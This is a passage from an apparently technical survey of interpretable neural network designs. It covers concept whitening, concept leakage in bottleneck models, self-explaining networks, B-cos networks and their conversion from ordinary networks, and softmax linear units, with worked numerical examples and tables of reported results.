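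In a final experiment, they pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, and the bottleneck models' was between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training and the background predicted them poorly. This protection depends on the concepts chosen, because if only one species had black wings, its background would predict them perfectly.

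### Concept whitening

A bottleneck discards information that its concepts don't capture. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) keeps the whole layer and changes only its axes, aligning each named concept with one axis and leaving the other axes unnamed. The concepts are at right angles, as in TesNet, but people choose and name them beforehand.

The method has three steps, which two neurons and four photographs are enough to show:

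| Photograph | Activations | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 9, 5 | 4, 1 | 1, -1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Wheels | 9, 7 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither (a tree) | 1, 1 | -4, -3 | -1, -1 | 0, -1.41 |
| Neither (a lake) | 1, 3 | -4, -1 | -1, 1 | -1.41, 0 |

Initially, the directions from zero to the whisker photograph and to the wheel photograph are only 9 degrees apart, so they look like nearly the same concept. This is mainly because all the activations are positive. Centring subtracts the average, (5, 4), and widens the angle to 23 degrees. The angle is still narrow because the two neurons' activations tend to rise and fall together. Whitening removes that correlation and gives both axes the same spread, here by subtracting half of the first activation from the second and then dividing the first by 4. The two photographs are then at right angles, but each still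 activates both axes. Rotating by 45 degrees puts whiskers on the first axis and wheels on the second.

A rotation leaves whitened data white, which is why the last step is free to serve the concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin choose the rotation that maximises

Σ over concepts j of the average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over photographs of concept j

where ψ(z) is the whitened activation and the axes qⱼ have length one and are at right angles to one another. In the example, each concept contributes 1.41, and no other rotation gives a higher total.

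The module replaces batch normalisation, a standard layer that centres each neuron's output and equalises the spreads but leaves correlations between neurons in place. Training mostly reduces the ordinary task loss, and after every 20 batches it updates the rotation using photographs of the concepts. These photographs can come from a different dataset, so the main one needs no concept labels. When the module was added to a trained network, one more pass through the data was enough.

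Chen, Bei and Rudin tested this on classifiers of 365 kinds of scene, with concepts such as "bed" and "airplane" from a dataset of labelled objects. Accuracy changed very little:

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

To measure how well the layer separates concepts, they divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 with whitening. Adding a loss that trained the first few neurons to classify the concepts lowered it only to 0.85. A network can therefore distinguish concepts quite well while representing them in nearly the same direction. They also measured each axis's purity, the AUC with which it ranks images of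 its own concept above images of the other 79 concepts. The whitened axes were generally purer than the best single filter of an ordinary network and the directions that two post hoc methods found.

An axis named for a concept can detect something simpler. When Chen, Bei and Rudin whitened the second layer, the images that ranked highest on the "airplane" axis had white or grey objects against blue backgrounds, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. In late layers, the photograph ranked higher on the "bed" axis. The early axes can therefore show how the network builds up a concept, as long as their names aren't taken literally. Requiring axes to be uncorrelated can also be too strict, since related things such as airplanes and sky appear together. Chen, Bei and Rudin suggest letting related concepts share a group of correlated axes.

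### Concept leakage

Concept units usually output a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no, and the exact score can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with cats, dogs and the concepts "fur" and "tail". Every cat and every dog has both, so the true concepts cannot separate the two animals. Suppose, though, that the network gives them slightly different scores, and f subtracts one score from the other:

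| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Fur - tail | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.73 | -0.03 | Dog |
| Dog, with fur corrected to 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Cat |

If any value above 0.5 counts as a yes, the network gets every concept right and classifies every animal correctly. But "fur: 0.73" is a code for "cat", which a reader could mistake for moderate confidence in fur. In the last row, a person correctly confirms that the dog has fur, and this makes the prediction wrong.

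Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the X-ray models for leakage by predicting the grade from one concept at a time, which should give poor predictions. Using the concept's true value, the error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Using the joint models' value for the concept, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so each value carried nearly all the information the models needed to predict the grade. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the joint model's value.

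Margeloiu and colleagues also produced heatmaps of the pixels that mattered for each bird concept. Those for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs, even after independent training. They caution that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concept units. Another likely reason is the majority vote, which gave every bird of a species the same wing-pattern label. A network can therefore predict the label from any feature that identifies the species, without using the wings.

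Sequential training also leaks, even though g is trained without the class labels and so cannot learn to encode them. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The true answer to both concepts is "no" for every digit, which allows only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

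The scores leak because each depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". For instance, a 9 might score 0.02 and a 0 might score 0.0001. Both count as "no", but the difference reflects the shape of the digit. In the experiment, the "is a 4" score correlated strongly (-0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the data. Even these leaked in the same way, and the leakage increased as more of them were added.

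The next experiment tested the effect of spare capacity, using artificial data with three independent concepts. The label was "yes" if at least two of the three were present. A jointly trained network with units for only two of the concepts should have been limited to an AUC of 0.875, but it reached 0.999 by encoding the third concept in those two units. Adding a third unit that was not assigned to any concept did not reliably fix this. The extra unit sometimes learned the missing concept and sometimes did not, and in some runs it encoded parts of the two named concepts.

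Concept whitening had a similar problem. In a whitened network for handwritten digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three concepts from any axis, even one assigned to a different concept. One reason is that the purity score reduces each activation map to a single number, whereas the next layer receives the whole map. Another is that uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. For example, if x is -1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x².

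### Hard concepts, side channels and concept vectors

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f, so that 0.73 and 0.70 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on two datasets whose concepts carried no information about the label. A network with unrounded ("soft") scores was still highly accurate, and rounding lowered its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that rounding doesn't fully stop the leak, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can describe an image in more detail than one would expect. They also noted that if soft scores predict the label much better than rounded ones, the list of concepts is probably missing something.

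Hard concepts usually lower accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues traced the drop to two causes. One is that networks predict each concept separately. If an animal could have either fur or scales, a network might give each a probability of 0.5, and drawing the two independently yields an animal with both a quarter of the time. Their autoregressive version predicts the concepts in order and bases each prediction on the earlier ones, so after predicting fur it can rule out scales. The table gives their results for birds. "All concepts right" is a demanding measure, since one mistake among the 112 concepts counts as a failure.

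| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model named the species correctly in most photographs but got at least one concept wrong in almost all of them. The autoregressive model was nearly as accurate on species and predicted the concepts far better. Correcting its concepts improved its species predictions, while correcting those of the soft sequential and joint models made their predictions worse. Part of the gain may be because the hard models used a two-layer f instead of the soft models' linear f, and trained for at least twice as many passes through the data.

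The other cause is an incomplete list of concepts, for which Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of extra yes-or-no units without names. This gives the missing information somewhere to go other than the named units. To show how much the network depends on the side channel, they define a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information that the concepts c provide about the label y, and the denominator is the information about y that c and the image x provide together. A score of 1 means the concepts are sufficient, and a score of 0.6 means 40% of the relevant information is missing from them. For fur and tail the score would be 0. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make corrections useless, because the network could infer the same concept again from the image. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, networks trained on only some of the concepts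 still responded well to corrections. Part of each decision depends on unnamed units in the side channel, but a user who needs a full explanation can average the side channel out and accept lower accuracy.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022) represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. They report that accuracy is as good as or better than that of networks without concepts, and that correcting concepts helps more than in ordinary bottleneck models. They say the vectors capture meaning beyond the concept labels. For example, a whisker vector could record that the whiskers are long and white, which would make the classifier more accurate. But it could also record that the sofa is green, which a reader could not tell from the name "whiskers".

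### Measuring leakage in 2025 and 2026

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels. Some researchers have worked on detecting leaks in image classifiers, which is difficult because a leak does not lower accuracy. Others have moved concept layers into language models.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a network's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the concepts "fur" and "tail" allow only 50% accuracy, so a network that gets every animal right leaks 50 points. However, a score of zero is weak evidence that a network does not leak. The joint X-ray model with all ten concepts had a much larger error than a predictor given their true values (0.42 against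 0.16), so this measure would show no leak, even though the tests with single concepts had shown a large one.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) avoids this problem by starting with the few concepts whose true values correlate least with the label. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the network's scores for them. If the classifier trained on the scores performs better, the scores contain information beyond those concepts. In the paper's example, a network that has to recognise men uses its "young" unit to record the name of a basketball team.

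Other measures use mutual information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, in which a unit reveals more about the label than its concept does, from inter-concept leakage, in which it carries information about other concepts. The fur score in the table above has task leakage of one bit, since true fur says nothing about whether an animal is a cat or a dog and the score settles the question. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both quantities for four designs:

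| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embedding model leaked nearly twice as much as the plain bottleneck on both measures, as expected, since its units can hold more information. These figures come from a single training run per design, on automatically discovered concepts, so the exact ratios may not hold. The energy-based design scores how well the image, concepts and label fit together, and the 2025 survey credits it with reducing leakage. *Measuring What Matters* instead attributes its low leakage to the fact that it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

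A penalty can also target the leak directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "minimal" bottleneck models, which predict each concept from its unit, as usual, and also predict the unit's value from the concept. Suppose the unit for "has fur" outputs 0.73 for cats and 0.70 for dogs, so that its value also encodes the species. A prediction based only on the presence of fur must be the same for both animals, so training the unit to match it would remove that difference.

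## Weights computed from the input, 2018 to 2025

Concept leakage shows that a unit's name does not guarantee what the unit computes. Another group of designs has no named units and is meant to keep the property that makes a linear model easy to check, namely that its output is the sum of one contribution per input. For example, if a cat detector's score is 2 × whiskers + 0.5 × watermark, the contributions for a photograph with both are 2 and 0.5, so the watermark supplies a fifth of the score.

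One fixed set of weights is too simple for most photographs, so these designs compute new weights for each input:

output = w(x) · x = w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + ...

Here x is the input, w(x) is the list of weights the network computes for it, and wᵢ(x)xᵢ is the contribution of input i. A contribution map is a picture of the contributions of all the pixels.

The formula guarantees very little by itself, because any function f fits it. The weights f(x) × x/‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x, always give the right output. If an opaque network outputs 10 for the input (3, 4), these weights are (1.2, 1.6). The contributions are 3.6 and 6.4, which add up to 10 but don't show how the network computed it. The designs therefore differ in what else they require of w(x).

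### The weights inside ordinary networks

For any one input x, the output of a ReLU network is already w(x)·x plus a constant, where w(x) is a vector of weights. Each ReLU either passes on its total or outputs zero, and with that pattern fixed, the network only multiplies and adds. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ - x₂), a second computes ReLU(x₂ - x₁), and the output is their sum. For the input (3, 1), only the first neuron is active, so the weights are (1, -1), the contributions are 3 and -1, and the output is 2. For (1, 3), only the second is active, and the weights are (-1, 1). In any ReLU network, w(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

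These weights are exact but hard to read. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *B-cosification* with the grid pointing game, which arranges nine photographs of different classes in a 3 by 3 grid and calculates what share of the positive contributions to each class's score comes from that class's photograph. Contributions spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. Those in an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 21.4%.

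Useful weights need not resemble the thing they detect. For example, a cat detector might have one input that measures whiskers plus background brightness, and another that measures background brightness alone. Weights of 1 and -1 recover the whisker value exactly. If the whiskers have a value of 1 and the background a value of 5, the inputs are 6 and 5, and their contributions are 6 and -5. The background input's contribution is nearly as large in magnitude as the whisker input's, although the background contains no information about cats. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that makes this point about linear classifiers in general.

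Biases, the constants that neurons add, cause another problem. With them, the output is w(x) · x + b(x), and b(x) does not belong to any pixel. A contribution map that leaves out b(x) is incomplete, and b(x) can decide the classification.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, addressed readability by replacing pixels with a few learned concepts and requiring the weights to change slowly. Their network computes

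f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + ... + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

One part of the network computes the concepts h, and another part, usually larger, computes their relevances θ. The network learns the concepts without labels by reconstructing the input from them, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive for any one input. A person interprets each concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another represented a stylised 2.

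A relevance should behave like a coefficient in a linear model, so that raising a concept by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 times its relevance. This fails if the relevance changes too. Suppose the only concept is h(x) = x and its relevance is also x, so the output is x². At x = 3 the relevance is 3, so raising x by 0.1 should add 0.3 to the output. Instead, the output rises from 9 to 3.1² = 9.61, an increase of 0.61.

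Training penalises this mismatch:

stability penalty = ‖∇f(x) - θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

∇f(x) is the input gradient, and J(x) contains the rate at which each concept changes with each input. In the example, the gradient is 6, the relevance is 3 and J is 1, so the penalty is 3. The penalty would be zero if the relevance were constant.

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. In some other tests, accuracy rose. On data about defendants, where the labels were risk scores from a private company's algorithm, the network reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 78.6%. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider this normal for a network of its size, but it is well below the 91.7% of Liang and colleagues' ordinary network.

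Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested whether relevant concepts mattered by setting one relevance at a time to zero and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. This is a weak test for such a network because setting θᵢ to zero lowers the class's score by exactly θᵢhᵢ, which guarantees some agreement between relevance and effect.

Their stability test is more informative. For each input, they searched nearby inputs for the one with the largest ratio

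‖θ(x) - θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) - h(x′)‖

and compared the result with the same kind of ratio for post hoc methods. The self-explaining networks were more stable on every dataset. The search was also more thorough for them, because it could follow their gradients, whereas the search against the post hoc methods could make only 40 to 200 attempts per input. A weaker search tends to miss the worst case, so the comparison probably favoured the post hoc methods.

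However, an explanation consists of both the relevances θ and the concepts h, and h appears only in the ratio's denominator, so a large change in the concepts makes the network look more stable. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They changed each pixel of a handwritten 9 by at most 0.3 so that its concepts came close to those of a 2. The altered digit still looked like a 9, the network still classified it as a 9, and the relevances barely changed. Across the test set, the concepts of an altered digit were typically closer to those of an image from another class than the concepts of two natural images of the same class are to each other.

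Zheng and colleagues also attacked a predecessor of ProtoPNet, an early prototype network that compares whole images. Its final weights are constant, so it has a perfect stability ratio of zero. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was at a distance of 0.23 from a prototype of a 2. After the attack, the image's nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2. They conclude that the concepts need a separate stability requirement, and suggest penalizing how fast h changes with the pixels or training on attacked images.

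### Weights that have to match the input

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, returned to pixels and approached readability differently. In their CoDA-Nets, a neuron can produce a large output only if its weights form the same pattern as its input. Each neuron computes its weights as

w(x) = g(PQx + b)

where P and Q are matrices that the network learns, b is a list of constants, and g rescales the result to a length of at most 1. The output is then

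w(x) · x = ‖w(x)‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w(x)) ≤ ‖x‖

The cosine between two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The neuron reaches its upper limit only when the cosine between its weights and its input is 1. Training a classifier raises the correct class's score, which here also turns the weights towards the direction of the input.

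For a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, x has 75 numbers. Q might reduce these to three and P would expand them back to 75, which takes 450 weights instead of the 75 in an ordinary filter. The narrow middle is as important as the limit on length. If w(x) could copy any input, it would match every input perfectly, so a match would carry no information. With only three numbers in the middle, the neuron can store only a few patterns, and they have to be ones that recur. Böhle and colleagues trained one such neuron to maximise its output on noisy copies of three handwritten digits, and its matrices came to encode the three digits without the noise.

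In classification, the weights also show evidence against a class. The network misread one digit, a 3 with an extended stroke at the top, as a 5. For the class "3", the weights on that stroke were negative. The background noise, which was unrelated to the classes, did not appear in the weights.

CoDA-Nets were about as accurate as ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. But they replace every filter with a more complicated unit, so converting an existing design takes more than changing a few lines of code.

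### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, obtained a similar effect by changing only the formula for a neuron's output. A B-cos neuron has ordinary weights, fixed after training, which it rescales to a length of 1. Its output is

(ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B-1)

where ŵ is the rescaled weights and B is a setting chosen in advance, usually 2. At B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. At higher values, the extra factor shrinks the output of any neuron whose weights point in a different direction from the input.

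For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. With the weights (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so at B = 2 the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output equals the weighted sum, 5.

| Weights | Cosine | Output at B = 1 | Output at B = 2 | Output at B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
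| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An ordinary neuron could make up for poor alignment with larger weights. For example, weights of (10, 0) give an output of 30. A B-cos neuron's output never exceeds the length of its input, however large its weights are, so the network can give the correct class a high score only if the neurons in every layer align with their inputs.

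Raising B changes which weights are best. Böhle and colleagues trained a single neuron to separate one cluster of points from another, in two tasks that shared the first cluster but not the second. At B = 1, the best weights marked the boundary between the clusters, so they differed between the tasks. At high B, the best weights were the same in both tasks and pointed at the shared cluster. The neuron then works somewhat like a prototype, since it responds to inputs that look like its weights.

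The whole network still reduces to one weighted sum for each input. Take a layer with the two neurons (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), again with B = 2 and the input (3, 4). Multiplying each neuron's weights by its cosine gives the weights that it effectively applies, which are (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The outputs are 1.8 and 5. Suppose the next layer has one neuron with the weights (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with (1.8, 5) is 0.956, so it effectively applies (0.574, 0.765) and outputs 4.86. Combining the layers gives

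0.574 × (0.6, 0) + 0.765 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.803, 0.612)

These weights apply directly to the original input. The contributions are 0.803 × 3 = 2.41 and 0.612 × 4 = 2.45, which add up to 4.86. The same multiplication works for any number of layers, and for any neuron inside the network as well as the final scores.

The extra factor also makes each layer non-linear, so the network doesn't need ReLUs. A plain B-cos network with nine convolutional layers reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A version in which each neuron computes two B-cos outputs and passes on the larger one reached 93.2%. In that version, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% and made the contribution maps much better at locating objects.

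The contribution maps also depend on how the network receives colour. A black pixel is normally (0, 0, 0), so its contribution is zero whatever the weights are. B-cos networks receive each pixel as (r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b), which makes black (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Each colour then has its own direction, so researchers can convert the weights back into colours and draw them as a picture. In these pictures, the weights for an owl look like an owl. Arya and colleagues drew the weights of ordinary networks in the same way and found them hard to interpret, so the colours alone do not make the pictures readable.

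### Accuracy and localisation on ImageNet

Böhle and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to newer convolutional networks and to vision transformers. A transformer's attention layers needed little change because they already have the form w(x) · x. Each position's output is a weighted sum of values from all positions, and the layer computes the attention weights from the input.

The table compares B-cos versions with ordinary networks on ImageNet. The last column gives the localisation score of Integrated Gradients, a popular post hoc method, on the ordinary network. The transformer tests used grids of four photographs, where an even spread would score 25%, so their localisation scores are not comparable with those of the convolutional networks.

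| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, B-cos | Localisation, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 76.6% | 91.3% | 27.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 23.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 23.1% |
| Transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% | 39.8% |
| Transformer, large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 74.0% | 41.8% |
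| Transformer, large, with four convolutional layers first | 77.9% | 77.8% | 87.3% | 42.0% |

Most convolutional networks lost 2 points of accuracy or less. The exceptions were the two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer design, which lost 4.4 and 5 points. Böhle and colleagues attribute this to a training procedure that other researchers had carefully tuned for the ordinary version. Small transformers lost much more than large ones. Much of the drop in accuracy comes from removing the biases. When Böhle and colleagues also removed them from the ordinary convolutional networks, the B-cos versions scored between 0.6 points lower and 6.2 points higher than those networks.

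Training most of the convolutional networks took 90 passes through ImageNet on four graphics processors. The ConvNeXt networks and a few others took 600 passes on eight. Each B-cos neuron computes the length of its input as well as the weighted sum, and the version with two outputs per neuron has twice as many weights.

The localisation gains are far too large to be accidental, and every network showed them, but they establish something fairly limited. The grids contained only photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. The score measures whether the contributions come from the right photograph, so it would be just as high if they came from the sky behind a bird as from the bird. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele report in the supplement to *B-cos Networks* that the weights for "gondola" and "golf cart" sometimes match the background. They consider this unsurprising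 because nothing in training requires the network to use only the object. Because the map shows such shortcuts, it is useful to someone looking for them.

A faithful contribution map can also be hard to read. Some B-cos networks, including a ResNet-18, learned to use the edges of the image as a substitute for the missing biases. Every image has these edges, so the networks used them to raise the scores of all 1,000 classes and then used the object to lower the wrong ones. The contribution maps reflected this correctly, so they highlighted the edges of every image for every class. The layer design alone did not prevent this, so Böhle and colleagues also changed the loss, raising the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/1,000. A network can reach this target with a score of zero for the wrong classes, so it no longer gains from pushing them down.

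They had good reason to avoid real biases. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with biases, the bias terms sometimes accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes, so a contribution map would have left out the main reason for the decision. The transformers still have a similar gap, because they add a learned code for each position to the image, and contributions from that code do not belong to any pixel.

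### Converting trained networks

B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch, and few groups can afford to retrain a large model just to make it easier to explain. Arya and colleagues found that an ordinary network is already nearly a B-cos network. With B = 1, the extra B-cos factor disappears. ReLUs are compatible with the contribution maps because, for any one input, they only multiply by 0 or 1. To accept six colour values instead of three, the first layer splits each weight w into w/2 for the normal colour and -w/2 for the inverted one. Both values are centred on zero, so 0.5 becomes -0.5 when inverted. With w = 0.8, the new sum is 0.4 × 0.5 + (-0.4) × (-0.5) = 0.4, the same as 0.8 × 0.5.

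Unlike the steps above, setting B to 2 and removing the biases change what the network computes. Arya and colleagues tried making these changes gradually, but making them all at once and then continuing training worked about as well. For ResNet-18, removing the biases raised the localisation score from 47.2% to 87.6%.

The last column below shows how many passes through ImageNet the converted network needed to match a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 passes.

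| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
| ResNet-50, better original training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| Transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
| Transformer, large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 66 |
| Transformer, large, with convolutional layers first | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | Never matched |

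Converting an ordinary network to a B-cos network was on average 5.2 times as fast as training a B-cos network from scratch, and gave 2.5 points more accuracy. The speed-up counts only the new training, which makes sense if the ordinary network already exists. Five of the twelve converted networks were also more accurate than the ordinary ones they came from, but the converted networks had up to 90 more passes of training, so this doesn't show that B-cos layers improve accuracy. The best ordinary ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points when converted. The speed-up was smallest for the largest transformers, although large models would benefit most from faster conversion.

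Arya and colleagues then converted CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space. They trained the converted image network to reproduce the original's embeddings, using much less data than the original training used. Its performance was fairly close to the original's when classifying images by matching them with captions such as "A photo of a cow".

The contribution maps for CLIP were less successful at first, because explaining the match between a caption and the whole image gave contributions scattered over the picture. Giving more weight to the positions in the final layer that best matched the caption made the maps much sharper. But those maps explain the reweighted match, not the one CLIP uses to classify the image, so part of the improvement comes from explaining a different number.

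*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies conversion to language models, where the contributions belong to words instead of pixels. It combines conversion with the fine-tuning that a pretrained model already needs for a task such as text classification, so it takes less compute than earlier B-cos methods. The paper also compares how converted and ordinary models learn during fine-tuning, and gives practical advice on building B-cos language models.

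### What an exact sum leaves out

Papers on B-cos networks call w(x) a faithful summary. This is arithmetically correct, because the network applies those weights to that input. But w(x) also depends on the input, and the weighted sum doesn't account for that dependence.

A B-cos neuron's contribution map can miss an input's effect on the output. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 0), input (3, 4) and B = 2 effectively applies the weights (0.6, 0), so the contributions are 1.8 and 0. But reducing the second input from 4 to 0 raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The map doesn't show this effect because it occurs through the cosine.

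This neuron's gradient, (0.984, -0.288), does predict the effect of small changes to the input. Multiplying it by the input gives contributions of 2.95 and -1.15, which also add up to 1.8. An exact sum therefore doesn't determine how much each input contributed. In Böhle and colleagues' tests, the contributions from w(x) located objects better than the gradient multiplied by the input did. That suggests they are more readable, but not that they are more correct. In a ReLU network without biases, the two sets of contributions are identical, so w(x) also predicts the effect of small changes. The stability penalty in self-explaining networks was meant to preserve this property, whereas B-cos networks lose it in exchange for alignment.

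The same omission affects attention layers. The sum includes what a layer reads from each position, but holds fixed how much attention each position receives. If a word's only role is to direct attention to another word, its contribution would be zero, even if the prediction would change without it. That word could be the most important one for explaining why a language model gave an answer.

A summary for one input may also fail for another. In the two-layer example, the weights for (3, 4) were (0.803, 0.612). Applied to (4, 3), they give 5.05, but the network outputs 5.60 because its weights for that input are (0.940, 0.614). The differences can be much larger in a real network. On ImageNet, a summary of one class score has 301,056 weights, with a different set for every photograph.

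When Böhle and colleagues shifted a photograph diagonally by up to four pixels, their transformers' maps stayed generally consistent, more so for transformers that begin with convolutional layers. Zheng and colleagues' attack shows that stable weights do not protect an explanation if the concepts it refers to can change. B-cos maps have no separate concepts to attack, and their contributions must add up to the score, so they are harder to change independently of the output than the heatmaps that Heo and colleagues manipulated. But many different maps can have the same total, so somebody might still be able to alter an image in a way that changes the map and not the score. Tests with shifted photographs and grids of ordinary ones do not check for this.

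The most useful feature of B-cos networks for reverse engineering may be that the sums also work for neurons in the middle layers. In layer 87 of a DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found directions in the embedding space that responded to bicycle wheels, red beaks and faces with headgear, across different colours, sizes and poses. They chose these examples from the directions that contributed most, so the examples don't show how many of the others are as clear. A picture of what activates a wheel detector in one photograph also doesn't explain how the network's fixed weights detect wheels in general. Explaining that requires layers whose weights people can analyse without first choosing an input, which is the appeal of bilinear layers.

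## New activation functions and layer types, 2022 to 2025

Since 2022, much of the work on readable layers has concerned language models. Most of these are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Two kinds of layer alternate in updating these lists. Attention layers move information between tokens, and neuron layers process each token separately. A neuron layer multiplies the token's list by a matrix of weights, applies an activation function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the list. In a small model, the list might have 512 numbers and the layer 2,048 neurons.

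Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had reverse engineered small transformers with only attention layers. Neuron layers were much harder because so many of their neurons seemed polysemantic. Before they built the toy models of superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to reduce this polysemanticity in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) by changing the activation function.

### Softmax linear units

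The usual activation function in transformers, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's total x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on x. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies it by a share that depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + ...)

If four neurons have the totals (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are 54.6 for each 4 and 2.7 for each 1, so the shares are 0.476 and 0.024. Multiplying each total by its share gives outputs of about (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024). The ratio of large to small values rises from 4 in the totals to about 80 in the outputs.

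This discourages superposition. The totals (4, 0, 0, 0) become (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron keeps nearly all its strength. The totals (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length but become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength.

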